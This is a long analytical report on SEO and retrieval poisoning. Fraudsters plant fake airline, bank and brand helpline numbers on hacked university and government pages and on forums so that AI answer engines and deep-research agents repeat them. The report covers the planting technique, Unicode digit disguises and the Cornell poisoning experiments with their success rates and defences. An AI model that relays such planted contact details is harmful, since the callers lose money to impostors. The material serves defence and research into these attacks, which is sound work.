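Made-up numbers seem to have been a minor problem in this test, given the 93% figure. When a system cited a source, it usually copied the number faithfully, but 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, most commonly GetHuman, which lists customer service numbers. Seer warns that numbers on such sites can be outdated or open to scammers. The 27% figure complicates the proposal to rely on Google's own databases. Seer suspects that business profiles often list a corporate office's number, which would be genuine but of little use to someone with a cancelled booking.

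A number that doesn't match the company's page may still be correct. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG, whose website lists different numbers for different countries. An AI Overview gave one number for IHG and another AI system gave a second, taken from a complaints site, and Seer accepts that all of them may reach the company. The 36% in the title therefore includes working numbers that were missing from the pages Seer had compiled, along with old numbers and perhaps some fraudulent ones. Seer doesn't say how many were fraudulent.

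Seer's figures for individual systems are also hard to reconcile with its overall figures. It calls Gemini the most accurate at 89% and ChatGPT the least accurate at 68%. An overall average on the same measure would have to fall between those two scores, but 27% and 64% are below that range and 93% is above it.

Different denominators might explain the gap, but only if the five systems between Gemini and ChatGPT all did about as badly as ChatGPT, or if Gemini gave a number much less often than the rest. If the 64% is a share of all answers and the scores for each system count only answers with a number, the comparable overall figure is 64% divided by 0.91, or about 70%. That is inside the range of the scores. But with Gemini at 89% and the other six systems at 68% or more, the average would be at least 71% if every system gave a number equally often. Seer does not state which measure or denominator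 it used for the individual systems, so the figures do not reconcile as published, and its ranking of the systems deserves little weight.

Seer also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells GEO services and advises companies to fix their customer service pages so that AI systems pick up the right number. The advice is sensible, but someone with no commercial interest in the result needs to repeat the test and find out who answers the numbers that don't match.

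### Rules on faked caller identity

Phone companies now block some fraudulent calls, but many of the rules target faked caller identity, where a fraudster rings someone and makes a false number appear on the screen. *Telephone scams (spoofing)*, a page by Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, says that since November 2024 operators there must block calls from abroad that appear to come from Swedish fixed numbers. Since March 2025 they must also block calls from abroad that appear to come from Swedish mobiles, once they have checked that the mobile is not in use abroad. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) updates the regulator's guidance to prevent fraudsters abroad from faking British mobile numbers.

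These rules work because the network can detect a contradiction, such as a call that arrives from abroad while displaying a domestic number. Rivlin's call contained no contradiction, because he dialled from his own phone and reached the number he dialled. The false information was a claim on the web that the number belonged to Royal Caribbean, and a phone company does not see that claim when it connects the call.

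Sweden went further on 1 August 2026. *Lag om ändring i lagen (2022:482) om elektronisk kommunikation* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires operators to refuse to transmit a message if traffic data give reason to believe that it is part of a fraud. Traffic data include details such as which number contacted which and when, but not what anyone said. The duty applies whether or not the number is faked, so the law is broader than a ban on false caller identity.

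Even so, Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer*, a Swedish news report, warns that the protection applies when a fraudster calls someone, and that calls people make to numbers from search results go through unhindered. The law's wording does not expressly exclude such calls. An operator might have grounds to block them if the traffic to a line looked suspicious, and the government can issue detailed rules on what operators must do. But a call to a false helpline leaves much the same record as a call to a real one, so in most cases the operator would have no reason to block it.

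### When the official channel fails

That leaves callers to do much of the checking themselves. In *Scammers impersonate airline customer service representatives* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tells stranded passengers to log in to their airline account and use the airline's official app, website, chat or phone number. It advises those already at the airport to speak to a representative in person. The alert is about fraudsters who approach travellers on social media, but the advice works just as well for false search results because it starts from a channel the company controls.

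Rivlin had tried to follow that advice before he heard from a fraudster. He opened the official app but could not find a number there, although Royal Caribbean says it shows the number in its apps and on its websites and invoices. The NZ Herald reports a similar case. A traveller who wanted to add a pet to a Delta booking found it too hard to get a number from the airline's website, searched Google instead and almost lost $660. Military Consumer, a US government site for service members and their families, describes it as ordinary for people to find no phone number on a company's website and then type the company's name into a search engine.

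The advice is therefore weakest for people who have already tried the official channel without success. Military Consumer also suggests calling the number on a bill. This avoids the problem of a poorly designed app, because customers usually receive a bill before anything goes wrong, but it only helps existing customers. A tenant who has just learned that a housing charity exists has no bill from it and no account to log in to.

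These checks also can't find a number for a company that doesn't have one. Swiggy told the family in the 2024 case that it had no official customer care number and that customers should use the chat in its app. When a company has no helpline, as with Facebook support, any helpline number given for it is false, and the safest answer an AI system can give is that there is no number to call. Seer found that the systems it tested sometimes say this.

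## False airline numbers planted on university and government websites

In July 2026 Marcia Hannon was arranging flights from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. Swiss International Air Lines had changed one of the flights, which left them too little time to change planes in Zurich. Hannon called the number on the tickets, but it was disconnected. The chat window on the airline's website showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour she hadn't moved up the queue. She then searched Google for a number, called the one it displayed and reached someone immediately.

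The man who answered offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He said Hannon only needed to sign a credit card authorisation form, which arrived by email with the Swiss logo on it. Moments after she approved the payment, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from an online marketplace with no connection to the airline. The card company had already flagged the charge as suspicious, and it refused the payment even though she had signed for it.

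Michelle Couch-Friedman, who takes up readers' complaints for a travel website, tells the story in The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google* (2026). Hannon had first tried the company's own paperwork and website, the channels that consumer agencies recommend, and searched only when both had failed.

She didn't note which website the number came from and remembered only that Google had presented it as the valid number for Swiss. Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*, a Swedish retelling, attributes the number to AI Mode, the version of Google search that writes a conversational answer. Couch-Friedman's account doesn't establish that, and her own searches show how false numbers get into Google's answers but not where Hannon's came from.

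### The hacked sites behind Google's answers

Couch-Friedman published her findings on 27 October, according to Travel Noire (2026). When she searched for "Swiss Air", AI Mode wrote an article from scraps of several websites. It highlighted numbers for fraudulent call centres and advised travellers to ask for a "tier-two claims agent". It cited a hacked page on the University of California, Merced, website. The university had already removed the page, but the text was still in Google's results.

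In response to a search about Swiss flight irregularities, AI Mode gave the number of another fraudulent call centre, calling it the airline's "Primary US escalation line". This time it cited a fertility clinic, whose staff had also found and deleted the planted pages. AI Mode presented the number as a way to get past front-line staff, which may appeal more than the airline's ordinary number to someone who has just spent an hour in a queue.

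Couch-Friedman then asked Google dozens of questions about refunds and flight changes at American, United and Delta. Rutgers University in New Jersey came up near the top for almost all of them. Hackers had uploaded hundreds of PDF files to its website, and these appeared in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search results. She could open the files from Google's links but couldn't reach them from the Rutgers site, which may be why the university hadn't noticed them. Its public relations department was sceptical until she sent the files' web addresses. The IT staff then found and deleted the files.

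AI Mode answered a search about changing a Royal Caribbean cruise with a false number next to the real one. The false number came from a PDF on the website of the Office of the National Coordinator, a federal office that deals with health information technology. AI Mode gave only one number for round-the-clock support at Expedia, the online travel agency, and it was false. Travel Noire traces that number to spam hosted on Google.com.

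Google told The Points Guy that its systems detect and remove spam, that it was still rolling out updates to strengthen them, and that users should report suspicious results. It had given a similar assurance in February. The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report*, a summary of a Wired article, mentions safeguards that Google said it had recently added to improve scam detection in AI Overviews. Hannon's call and Couch-Friedman's searches both came later. The safeguards may still stop many false numbers, but Google has given no figures to show whether they do.

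Couch-Friedman thinks Google is getting worse at detecting fraudsters. She is well placed to notice new tricks, but most people who write to her are travellers in trouble, so her caseload can't show how Google's detection rate has changed.

### How planted text reaches an answer

Two security companies had described the method before Hannon's search. ZeroFox published *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* in July 2025, and Aurascape announced similar findings that December. The fraudster writes text that looks like a help page, with a question a customer might type, such as how to speak to a person at a certain airline, and a short answer that gives his own number. He places this text on a reputable website, then repeats it on sites that accept posts from anyone. ZeroFox found copies on the book discussion site Goodreads, and Aurascape found false numbers in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews.

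Fraudsters may not always have to break into the reputable site. ZeroFox advises universities and government bodies to require a login or a bot check on pages where people can upload documents, which suggests that some of those pages have neither.

The question-and-answer form works well because search tools look for passages that resemble the user's question, and a passage that begins with the same question is a close match. The airline's own contact page may be a poorer match, particularly if it shows a phone number only after the visitor chooses a country and a type of problem.

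Fraudsters don't write these documents for human readers. Couch-Friedman says anyone who opened the PDF on the federal site would recognise it as spam. A person who sees only Google's single, neatly written answer gets no sign that it came from spam.

The AI systems in Aurascape's tests fetched the false numbers while composing an answer, according to Gizmodo. The planted text doesn't change the model itself. Bullock, in *SEO Poisoning*, a post on ZeroFox's blog, writes that fraudsters are effectively training language models to repeat false information, but if that were so, deleting a page would not help until the developer had trained a new model. Because the systems look the numbers up, a false one should disappear from answers once the search engine has dropped every copy of the page. In the cases Couch-Friedman followed, this took days and sometimes weeks.

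*Dial F for Fraud*, a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes similar PDFs on 14 websites that hackers had probably compromised, including local government and university pages. The PDFs gave false support numbers for the payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Graphika traced one of the numbers through nearly identical scams back to November 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. More recently, an AI Overview listed a false number as a main contact among genuine advice. Some people who searched for these numbers wanted to report a fraud they had already suffered.

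### What ZeroFox and Aurascape observed

ZeroFox's researchers were looking for a travel company's contact details when they found a PDF with false ones on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. The PDF was among the first Bing results. They then found dozens of similar files for companies in several industries, all less than 24 hours old. Other files were on the websites of several more universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator.

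All of that concerns ordinary search. ZeroFox's evidence about AI is a screenshot of an AI-written Google result that repeats a number from a file on a University of Texas site. ZeroFox says it reproduced the effect with other numbers and brands, but doesn't say how many it tried. It also claims that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources partly by their domain, but presents no test of either system to support this.

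The title of Bullock's post also includes ChatGPT, but she describes only Gemini and Google as having repeated a planted number. Bullock, who works in content marketing, calls the problem a "trust crisis". ZeroFox's analysts had rated their report's criticality as low.

Aurascape's researchers asked an assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave a fraudulent call centre's number and labelled it official. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, it gave the same US number and described it as commonly used. Google's AI Overview returned several false numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step instructions for booking.

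In other tests the assistants gave the right number but had also drawn on pages that contained false ones. Qi Deng, who led the research, predicts that it is only a matter of time before more of these pages affect the answers. The same tests can also support a more hopeful reading, since the assistants answered correctly despite retrieving bad pages.

A Gizmodo reporter tried to repeat the result but couldn't get a false number. Perplexity referred the reporter to the contact channels on Emirates' website. When the reporter pressed for a number, its answer was that several conflicting ones were online and that many belonged to outside agencies. Perplexity may have fixed the problem after hearing about Aurascape's work, or its answers may vary from one attempt to the next, and a single test can't show which explanation is right.

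Aurascape's belief that it found the first real-world campaign of this kind is hard to accept, because ZeroFox had described nearly the same thing five months earlier. Aurascape's announcement omits how many questions the researchers asked, so readers can't use it to calculate how often an assistant gives a false number. Neither company identifies a caller who lost money.

ZeroFox sells a service that finds and removes false content about a client's brand, and Aurascape sells software that monitors how a client's employees use AI, so both would benefit if the threat sounded new and widespread. But the central claim, that fraudsters plant false airline numbers on trustworthy websites, no longer depends on them. Rutgers found the files on its own servers, and it had good reason not to want them there. The targets also go well beyond a few airlines. Israeli researchers later detected campaigns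 against 374 brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*.

### More than 5,000 calls in Norway

The best figures on how many people call such numbers come from Norway. In December 2026, the public broadcaster NRK investigated three Norwegian phone numbers that fraudsters had presented as customer service for the airlines SAS and Norwegian. According to Dagens PS, the fraudsters had spread the numbers through fake websites and Instagram so that AI systems would pick them up. The phone companies Telenor and Telia had recorded over 5,000 calls to the three numbers since 1 September, more than 900 of which lasted over ten minutes.

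A call of that length suggests the caller believed the person on the other end, at least for a while. If all 900 or so came from people who thought they were talking to the airline, then roughly 18% of calls did. The number who lost money is unknown, because both airlines declined to tell NRK how many customers had been defrauded. The call records also can't show whether a caller found the number in an AI answer, an ordinary search result or an Instagram post.

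Carl Petter Benestad looked for SAS customer service after the airline cancelled his flight. Moja Norwegia's *Fake airline hotlines*, an account for Polish readers in Norway, says he spent 37 minutes on the phone with a man called Edward, who helped him change his booking. During the call, Benestad made two payments to SAS and a third, of 9,906 kroner, to the fraudsters. The first two payments could easily convince a caller that he was dealing with the airline.

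NRK's investigation also shows that phone companies can sometimes act on calls that people place themselves. All three numbers have been blocked. Telia had leased two of them to an Irish internet telephony provider and ended that contract, but stressed that the provider had not necessarily broken the law. These steps came only after thousands of calls, and a fraudster can rent and plant a new number.

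### What a .edu or .gov address proves

Normally, only accredited US colleges and universities can register a .edu domain, and only US public bodies can register a .gov domain. A .edu or .gov address is therefore good evidence of which institution controls the domain, but not of who wrote a particular file on it. A large university may have hundreds of websites for departments, research centres and student groups, each with its own software and passwords. ZeroFox's list includes the sites of an Alzheimer's research centre and a school of public policy.

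Even a genuine university page would be weak evidence of an airline's phone number. Rutgers's reputation for research and teaching doesn't give it special knowledge of how to reach Delta. Its travel office might list an airline's number for staff, but the list could be years out of date. The airline decides what its number is, so a page on its official domain is the one to trust.

An unrelated university page can even be evidence against a number. Suppose that one genuine airline number in 1,000 appears on such a page, because universities rarely have a reason to publish them. Suppose also that one false number in 50 does, because fraudsters seek these pages out. The odds that the number is genuine then change by a factor of

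0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 1/20.

A phone number that had even odds of being genuine beforehand would drop to odds of 1 to 20, or a little under 5%. Both frequencies are invented, but the factor is below 1 whenever false airline numbers are more likely than genuine ones to appear on university pages. Couch-Friedman's searches suggest that this may now be true.

Language models may well draw the opposite conclusion. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and varied the source attached to each version. It used invented sources so that the models' existing associations with real newspapers or agencies wouldn't affect the result. The models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. This makes ZeroFox's claim about domains more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the study tested only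 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Gemini and Copilot may behave differently.

Preferring institutional sources is sensible in most cases, since a health ministry, for example, is usually a better guide to vaccines than an anonymous post. It is a mistake when a fraudster can publish under the institution's web address without its knowledge, or when the institution has no connection with the question.

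### Five pages by one author

The method also relies on repetition. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a secondary account of Aurascape's work, reports that the AI Overview cited ten sources for its false Emirates information and that hackers or spammers had tampered with all ten. Additional sources are stronger evidence for a number only if more people have checked it independently.

Suppose someone finds a phone number online and thinks the odds that it's genuine are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. She then finds it on five pages. Each page multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, as in the Quellmoor example, and this ratio has to account for the pages she has already seen.

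Assume that this ratio is 6 for a page whose author has checked the number independently. If five authors have each done so, the odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 ÷ 9 = 864,

or 864 to 1. She can be almost certain that the number is genuine.

If one person wrote all five pages, the first page still multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6 to 9, or 2 to 3. The other four are copies that would contain the same number whether it was genuine or false, so each has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The probability that the number is genuine is therefore only 40%, even though all five pages agree.

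A reader usually can't tell for certain which situation she is in, but even a slight suspicion of copying matters. Its effect can be calculated by assuming that a page gives the number with probability 0.6 if the number is genuine and 0.1 if it is false, which keeps the ratio at 6, and that copying is equally likely in both cases.

| Chance that one author wrote all five pages | Odds that the number is genuine | Probability |
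|---|---|---|
| 0% | 864 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | about 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 50% | about 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 100% | 2 to 3 | 40% |

A 1% chance of a common author reduces the odds that the number is genuine from 864 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Five independent authors would almost never give the same false number, but one author can easily repeat it, so copying is a much better explanation for agreement on a false number, even if it seemed unlikely at first. The 1% assumption also makes the number look more reliable than it should, because fraudsters probably copy their text more often than honest authors do.

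Language models seem to make the mistake that the calculation identifies. In Schuster's experiments, repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse the models' preference for institutions. An airline's real number on its official domain could therefore lose to a false one that appears in many forum posts. Schuster proposes a method that reduces this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Reducing the bias would help against copied forum posts, but less against a file on a government website, because the models prefer institutional sources.

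Shared details sometimes reveal copied pages. Graphika noticed that unrelated websites displayed the same small browser icon, which didn't match their domains. In Aurascape's tests, Perplexity gave the same number for Emirates and British Airways. Google and ChatGPT had similarly given the number from Alex Rivlin's case as the contact for competing cruise lines. A program could check for such overlaps without knowing any of the companies' correct numbers.

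### A planted sentence in research reports

A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026) tested whether running many searches makes an agent safer by making any false page a small part of what it reads. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, from Cornell Tech in New York, suspected that the searches would keep returning the same few pages, some of which anyone could edit.

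The researchers collected 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one subject, such as cancelling a Comcast internet contract, choosing antivirus software or finding an alternative to AAA, the American motoring club. They put the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these agents retrieved came from Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar sites. Some pages came up repeatedly, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions in the same group. Questions about cancelling a service, the closest in the test to a customer support call, produced some of the most repetition.

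The team then invented a product or service for each group and wrote about 13 words recommending it. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added these words to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page. The agent received the planted text only if its searches returned that page. The team didn't post the text on the web, where real people might have read it.

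| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the planted text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| All runs in which the report named the invented product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Runs with the planted text in which the report named it | 51% | 49% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the planted content in 38% to 51% of cases. Those figures match the bottom row of the table, which counts only runs in which the agent received the text. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product, which is still a lot for one altered search extract. No report named the product unless the agent had received the text.

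When the team used whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The agents still named the product in their reports in 30% to 53% of the runs where the planted text reached them.

The results also depended heavily on the subject. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the exposed runs, depending on the agent. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's exposed runs and in at most 30% of any other agent's. The paper speculates that an unknown roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, while a model is more likely to reject an unknown cryptocurrency. If so, the results for a false helpline would probably be closer to those for the roadside service, because customer support numbers are common on web pages.

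After an early version of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. The team therefore tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent 99 times, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

None of these tests involved phone numbers, which limits the comparison with planted airline numbers. A request for the best brunch has many acceptable answers, so an added suggestion doesn't contradict the others, but a planted airline number contradicts the one on the airline's official domain. A careful system could detect that conflict. The agents also used GPT-4o-mini for writing, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

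The researchers could not test the commercial agents in the same way without planting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical, so they looked only at what those agents cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

### The defences Zhang and colleagues tried

Zhang and colleagues first tried to detect the planted text by its style. Some earlier attacks used gibberish strings of words chosen by an optimisation program. A filter can catch these by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. The recommendations in this experiment were fluent, and on average they made the extracts slightly more predictable than real posts. A perplexity filter would therefore have been more likely to remove genuine users' comments than the planted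 ones.

Another language model could check whether each retrieved passage was written to manipulate an AI system. The team did not estimate how well this would work, but they estimated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The higher range may be the relevant one for phone numbers, since the planted files on university sites are not user-generated pages in the usual sense.

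The team also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each poisoned report with a clean one on the same question and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions in the same group. They conclude that this kind of filtering doesn't work. The comparison is a little unfair, because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. The conclusion is still plausible, since one added recommendation changes very little of a long report, and a wrong phone number would change even less.

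Blocking user-generated sites altogether stopped the attack. The researchers removed eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results, and the agent then used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The average quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, although the abstract says that blocking these sites degrades the reports. The researchers suspect that their measures miss much of the value of first-hand accounts. That is reasonable for questions about restaurants, but it matters much less for an airline's phone number, because finding one doesn't require other customers' opinions.

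The paper acknowledges that a list of blocked sites can miss ordinary websites that hackers have compromised. Blocking Reddit and YouTube would not have kept out the files at Rutgers, UC Merced or the fertility clinic, because none of those websites would be on a list of places where strangers can post.

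## Reports of false contacts that Google and OpenAI declined

In September 2026 the security company Vigilance Security described a campaign, which it named Dark Sourcery, that used social media, government websites and university websites together. Blocking Reddit and YouTube alone would not stop such a campaign. The company's researchers had found false contacts for 374 brands in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They reported this to Google and OpenAI, and both companies declined the reports.

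Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz led the study. All three are veterans of classified Israeli intelligence units and live in New York, according to mako's *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI?* (2026), an early report on an Israeli news site. The brands include the airlines Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, also reports a false support line for HP printers.

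The fraudsters planted phone numbers, email addresses, fake login pages and fake software updates. A fake login page can collect a password without a fraudster answering a phone.

Fraudsters planted the false contact details in many places. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), a report on a Russian-language Israeli site, lists Instagram, Tumblr, Medium, GitHub Pages and the programming practice site LeetCode, along with video descriptions, fundraising sites, job boards and event listings. PDF files were especially common. The study also mentions two charities, New Zealand's Mental Health Foundation and the National Foundation for Cancer Research, but that alone does not show whether fraudsters posted on a charity's site, posed as the charity or did neither.

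Simon, the company's vice-president for research, told the trade publication Dark Reading that the fraudsters combined sites that seem authoritative with forums, social networks and reviews. IlSoftware.it reports that Vigilance believes the mixture works better than either kind of site alone. That would fit Schuster's experiments, in which language models preferred institutional sources but repetition could override this. A fraudster who uses both kinds of site benefits whichever tendency is stronger in a given system.

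Much of the planted text concerned urgent problems, such as a cancelled flight, a locked bank account or a money transfer. The researchers think the fraudsters chose these subjects so that people would call at once instead of checking the company's website. But Globes reports that even a question about a branch's opening hours could produce a false number.

### What happened on the calls

The researchers rang some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian news report, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. Globes also describes professional-sounding call centres that offer changes a customer might really need, but charge far more than the official rate.

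The second practice is harder to recognise as fraud. A traveller who pays $300 for a change that the airline makes for $50 may get a valid ticket and never complain. Some of these call centres may be travel agencies that do the work but hide who they are. The calls are still good evidence that the numbers were false contacts, because the people who answered did not act for the companies whose names they used.

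Kurir does not report how many calls were made, so the proportion of the lines that led to a request for card details is unknown. The number of victims is also unknown. IlSoftware.it cites reports from the Japanese technology site GIGAZINE that people had payment information stolen after calling false numbers from AI answers, but gives no total. No phone company has published call records for Dark Sourcery like those from the Norwegian case.

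### How Vigilance counted 374 brands

Vigilance built a system that questioned the three AI services and examined their answers and sources. The system recorded an attack when an answer contained a false contact detail and relied on a source that appeared to exist to spread false information. The second condition excludes numbers that a model invented or that were out of date.

On this definition, a single false answer could put a brand on the list. The count therefore measures how widely the fraudsters spread their efforts, and is little guide to how often a customer of Delta or Chase would receive a false number. It also depends on the company's own judgement of which pages were malicious. IlSoftware.it cautions that 374 is the firm's figure, not an independent census of the web. The true number could well be higher, since the researchers concentrated on questions in English.

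Vigilance has some incentive to report a large figure. Lasker calls the lack of protection "the systemic gap we are working to close today", which suggests that the company hopes to sell a remedy. But Couch-Friedman, who has no security product to sell, had already found much the same thing.

According to mako, the study cites an Exploding Topics survey for the claim that 92% of users do not verify AI answers at all. This misreads the survey's 8%, which counts only people who always follow the links. The other 92% may include people who sometimes do.

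NEWSru.co.il reports tens of thousands of malicious pages in total, while Globes reports thousands of new posts every day. If there were 40,000 pages and fraudsters added 2,000 a day, the total would equal only 20 days of posting. Either the campaign was growing very quickly, or sites were deleting most of the pages soon after they appeared, or Vigilance had found only a small part of them. The best response depends on which explanation is right. If sites already delete pages quickly, for example, the best further step would be to stop AI systems from retrieving very new pages when they answer questions about contact details.

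### Disguised numbers and leftover copies

Some of the planted phone numbers contained emojis and unusual characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code, includes several characters that look like the same digit. A simple filter that searches for a known false number in plain digits will miss a version written with these lookalikes. An AI system can often still read that version, as a person can, and may print the number in plain digits in its answer.

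The usual defence is to convert every variant to a plain digit and remove the decoration before comparing the number with a list. Filtering the finished answer as well can catch numbers the first check missed, since the model may have removed the disguise itself. The disguise can also be evidence of fraud, because an airline has little reason to replace the digits themselves. A telephone emoji beside the number is weaker evidence, since honest businesses use them on social media.

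Globes reports that cached copies of deleted pages, such as those on archive.org, continue to supply AI systems with false contacts. Its conclusion that individual takedowns are futile is too strong, since deletion eventually cleared the false numbers in Couch-Friedman's cases from Google's results. An archived copy does harm only if an AI system retrieves it, and a search company can exclude archives when answering questions about phone numbers without deleting the archived copies.

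Blocking the number may be more effective than blocking the page. Once a company knows that a number is false, it can stop its system from giving that number as the airline's, whether the source is a PDF, a forum or an archive. The fraudster then has to rent another line and plant the new number. This works only if someone reports the false number to the company, as the researchers tried to do.

### How the companies replied

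Google ruled the report out of scope for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws in its products. OpenAI closed its report as not reproducible, saying that a language model's answers vary from one query to the next. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which relies on the publication Israel Defense, gives the same two reasons as Globes. Both accounts appear to come from the researchers, and neither quotes a Google or OpenAI spokesperson.

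The researchers also contacted security teams at some of the impersonated companies. Most replied that no one had breached their internal systems, so they were not responsible for the problem and could not fix it.

Google's position is stronger than Lasker allows. Reward programmes exist to find faults in code so that engineers can repair them. When an AI Overview repeats a false number from a hacked university page, the software may be working as designed, and the fault lies in its source material. Rewards would also give people an incentive to plant false numbers, wait for an AI Overview to repeat them and then claim payment for finding them. Google can rule a report out of scope for a reward and still have its spam-removal teams act on it.

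It is unclear from accounts of the case whether Google passed the report to those teams. Google tells users to report suspicious results, but each report covers only one answer. That suits a traveller who has noticed a bad number, but it is a poor way to submit evidence about tens of thousands of pages. Google could give researchers somewhere to send such evidence without paying for it.

An impersonated company knows which phone numbers are its own, so it can tell a search company that a number is false with more authority than any researcher. It can also keep its real numbers working and easy to find. Marcia Hannon's tickets carried a disconnected number, so an intact server didn't help her. The impersonated companies don't control Instagram, a university's servers or ChatGPT, however, and a bank can't read every new post on the web.

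Lasker wants technology companies to recognise false information in AI answers as a security vulnerability. This would help if companies also set deadlines and assigned staff to fix it. But applying the label to all false information would make every wrong date or misquoted poem a security issue, and a team that received all those reports might take longer to reach one about a false helpline. A narrower category, limited to contact details and login pages that lead people to an impostor, would be easier to defend.

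### An error that appears in 2% of answers

OpenAI's objection is partly correct. The researchers themselves stressed that most of their results were statistical, NEWSru.co.il reports, because an attack did not succeed every time they repeated the same query. They and OpenAI disagree over whether a failure to repeat the result is a good reason to close the report.

Suppose an AI system gives a false phone number for an airline in 2% of its answers, and each answer is independent. An employee who checks a report of the false number by asking once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If she asks five times, the chance is still 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so she will probably conclude that the system is working.

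Now suppose that customers ask the same question 100,000 times. The expected number of false answers is

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000.

No one can predict which customers will get them, but the total would fall within 100 of that figure about 98% of the time. If one in ten of those customers called, the fraudster would receive around 200 calls.

To have a good chance of seeing the false number, the employee needs many more attempts. The probability of at least one false answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

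ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 queries. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Share of answers with the false number | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | False answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence of safety. A system that gave the false number in 45% of its answers would still answer correctly five times in a row about 5% of the time.

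The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has published a real rate for fraudulent numbers. Seer Interactive's test did not separate fraudulent numbers from other mismatches, but it gives an idea of how much work a proper measurement would take. Banks were the largest group, with 338 queries about 30 brands, and 95% of the answers included a phone number. If 2% of all 338 answers had contained a fraudster's number, checking who answered each line would have turned up about seven. But with only about 11 queries per bank, the test would have missed a 2% rate at any one bank about 80% of the time.

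Real queries are also less independent than the calculation assumes. A system may store an answer and show it to many people, so 149 repetitions might all test the same answer. The results can differ by country or exact wording, and they change when a site deletes the page, as seems to have happened in the Rivlin case. An employee who repeats a query a week after the researchers ran it may get different search results.

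OpenAI has good practical reasons to want a repeatable fault. Screenshots are easy to fake, and researchers who ask about hundreds of brands will get some odd answers by chance. Engineers also need to know whether a repair has worked. If a false number appeared in 2% of answers before the repair, one correct answer afterwards is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.1% would take 2,995 correct answers in a row.

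These are reasons to ask for better evidence, and researchers can supply it. A useful report would give the exact question, the dates, the number of attempts, the number of false answers and the pages the system cited. The planted page stays the same from query to query, so anyone at OpenAI can open it, see the number and ask the airline whether it is genuine. A company that stores its system's answers could also search them for the number, which would find cases that no retry would reproduce. According to Globes, the researchers had supplied documented evidence of active scams. If that evidence identified the pages, OpenAI could have checked them without getting ChatGPT to repeat the false answers.

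### Who could be legally responsible

A caller who loses money to a false helpline has the strongest claim against the fraudster, but that claim is often worth the least because the fraudster may be abroad and almost impossible to identify. The caller might therefore turn to the site that carried the number, the company whose AI system repeated it, or the company the fraudster impersonated.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on impersonating government and businesses took effect in April 2024. It prohibits anyone from falsely posing as a public body or a business, which it defines to include non-profit organisations. The Commission can seek refunds and civil penalties under the rule, but callers cannot sue under it. A scammer who answers the phone as Delta clearly breaks the rule, but the provider of an AI system that gives out his number probably does not, because the system is not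 posing as Delta.

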